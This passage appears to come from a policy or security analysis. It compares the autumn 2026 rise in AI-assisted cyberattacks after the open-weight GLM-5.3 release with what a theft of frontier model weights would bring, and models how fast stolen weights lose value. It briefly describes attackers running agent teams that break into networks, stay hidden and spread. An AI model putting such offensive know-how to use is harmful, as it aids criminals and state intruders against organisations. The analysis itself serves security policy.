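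The rise in disclosed flaws doesn't by itself show that attacks rose. Much of it probably comes from defenders searching harder, which the argument from access predicts. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. But the total has grown so much that, at that share, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded by mid-November, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in all of 2025. The share for recent flaws could also still rise, because attackers have had less time to use them.

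Reports of attacks rose as well. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

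### How much of the rise came from open models

The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but other things changed in the same weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The large number of published fixes gave every attacker more N-days to work from, with or without a new model. Some of the increase in Japan could also reflect companies getting better at noticing and reporting breaches. There is no comparable region without access to GLM-5.3, so nobody can separate its effect from these other causes.

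The British agency said attackers got their AI from cheap open models and from illicitly resold access to other models, but it didn't say how much of the rise came from each. Lambert had argued in early October that closed models were behind most of the publicly documented attacks. That is partly because Anthropic can detect and record attacks that use Claude, while nobody can monitor what attackers do with a private copy of an open model such as GLM-5.3.

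The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. That sounds more like criminals using AI for ordinary work than like a wave of zero-days from a model that can build browser exploits.

Joshua Saxe had expected something like this. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that agents running on private computers could help with many tasks at once. An attacker could have a team of agents break into a network, stay hidden and spread, checking on them only occasionally. This requires privacy and a competent model more than it requires the world's best exploit writer.

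If Saxe is right, ExploitBench scores poorly predict most of the harm from open models. The typical criminal would also gain little from stolen weights, because GLM-5.2 already offered a competent model they could use privately in June. Stolen weights would mainly help attackers whose targets already have basic defenses in place.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, drew a broader conclusion from the same model. Uren interpreted a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that its cyber agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict powerful hacking tools to people with good intentions.

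That was nearly right as a forecast but premature as a description of June, because GLM-5.2 built almost no full exploits on the tests that Mythos Preview passed. GLM-5.3 arrived two months later. Organisations that fixed serious flaws in those two months benefited from the extra time, even if the restrictions were bound to fail eventually.

### Where a theft would differ from a release

Releasing a model's weights also helps defenders. The security company Aikido used GLM-5.3 to build Altar, a tool that lets customers search their code for flaws without sending it to an outside cloud. Antipov reports that in Aikido's own tests, the full model found 25 of 32 known flaws in at least one of three attempts. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack when commercial models wouldn't help. Stolen weights would give these benefits only to the thief, so each attacker could do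 more harm after a theft than after a release.

Far fewer attackers would use stolen weights, however. GLM-5.3 is available to every criminal with a modest budget, and its size makes it cheap to run. At one byte each, its 320 billion parameters fill 320 gigabytes, half the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips. That server would cost about $800 a day at the price implied by Lambert's estimate for Mythos, a little over $4 per chip per hour, compared with his figure of $10,000 for Mythos.

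Many attackers don't need their own server, because companies rent out open models through APIs. UK AISI estimated that an attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they resembled. A thief can't use such companies to run a stolen model without giving them the weights.

Even a single attacker, such as an intelligence service that wants access to ten ministries, can do serious damage that never appears in a breach count. The autumn's figures mostly measure common crime, so they would be weak evidence about the harm from a state stealing weights even if GLM-5.3 had caused the whole rise.

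A release is also public. Z.ai announced the model's scores and gave two weeks' notice before releasing the weights. Government institutes tested the model, newspapers wrote about it, and security teams could plan for attackers who had it. A theft may go unnoticed. Mozilla could learn from Epoch AI which flaw GLM-5.3 had exploited in Firefox, because Epoch AI could download the same model as the attackers. Outside researchers could not run that test on a stolen model that the developer had kept to itself.

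The biggest difference is timing. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, partners in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had found thousands of serious flaws and fixed some of them. The release therefore tested what a model like Mythos Preview could do after defenders had had time to prepare, whereas a theft in April would have come before they were ready.

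This weakens Lambert's claim about April more than anything that happened in October does. Even if the damage from GLM-5.3 had been small, part of the reason could be that Anthropic initially restricted Mythos to defenders. We can't estimate any such effect from the release, because we would need to know what would have happened if Mythos had leaked on its first day.

The release gave a new tool to more attackers than a theft would, but it gave each of them a smaller lead. So the events of autumn 2026 are a better guide to what happens once a stolen model has spread among criminals than to the first months after a state steals it.

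### How long stolen weights keep their value

Once attackers can download an equally good model, stolen weights give a thief no added advantage in attacking software. With a lag of four to seven months, a copy stolen on the day of release keeps its advantage for about that long, and one stolen three months later keeps it for one to four months.

This is a shorter period than Commey assumed. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 per year, attackers wait almost 13 months on average for a substitute. An average wait of seven months corresponds to a rate of about 1.7 per year, and four months to a rate of 3. At these higher rates, a thief can expect a smaller share of the original gain to remain after six months.

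| Average wait for a substitute | Rate per year | Expected gain left after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 13 months | 0.95 | 62% |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 42% |
| 4 months | 3 | 22% |

The gain would shrink in uneven steps as new open models appeared. For example, GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap with Mythos Preview at building V8 exploits in a single release, which was hard to predict from the near-zero scores of earlier open models.

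Whether an open-weight model is a good enough substitute for stolen weights also depends on the target. A gang that sends phishing emails and looks for old, unpatched servers may have had a good enough model since June. A state agency that wants to break into the current version of Chrome may still lack one, since GLM-5.3 failed at that in Epoch AI's tests. Stolen weights therefore stay valuable longest to attackers like the state agency, which are also the most able to steal them.

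The thief also falls behind defenders, but on a different schedule. Defenders soon get a newer model, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5, but they still have to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. At the dashboard's rate of about 100 open-source patches a month, a lag of four to seven months allows only 400 to 700 patches.

Some of what a thief gains in those months outlasts the advantage. An intruder who gets into a ministry in the second month can still be there in the twelfth, and stolen documents can't be taken back. A private stock of zero-days stays useful until someone else finds and fixes the flaws.

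A single theft of weights gives the thief a lead of a few months over open models. Someone with lasting access to the developer's network could keep that lead by copying each new model as the company finishes it.

The lag of open models could change, because it depends on companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot continuing to publish their best weights. Moonshot has already removed attack material from one model before publishing it. If others do the same, or if developers get better at stopping distillation, stolen weights will keep their value for longer. If open models catch up faster, a developer will have less reason to guard an old model's weights for their hacking capabilities, though it may still need to guard them for what they can do in biology or AI research.
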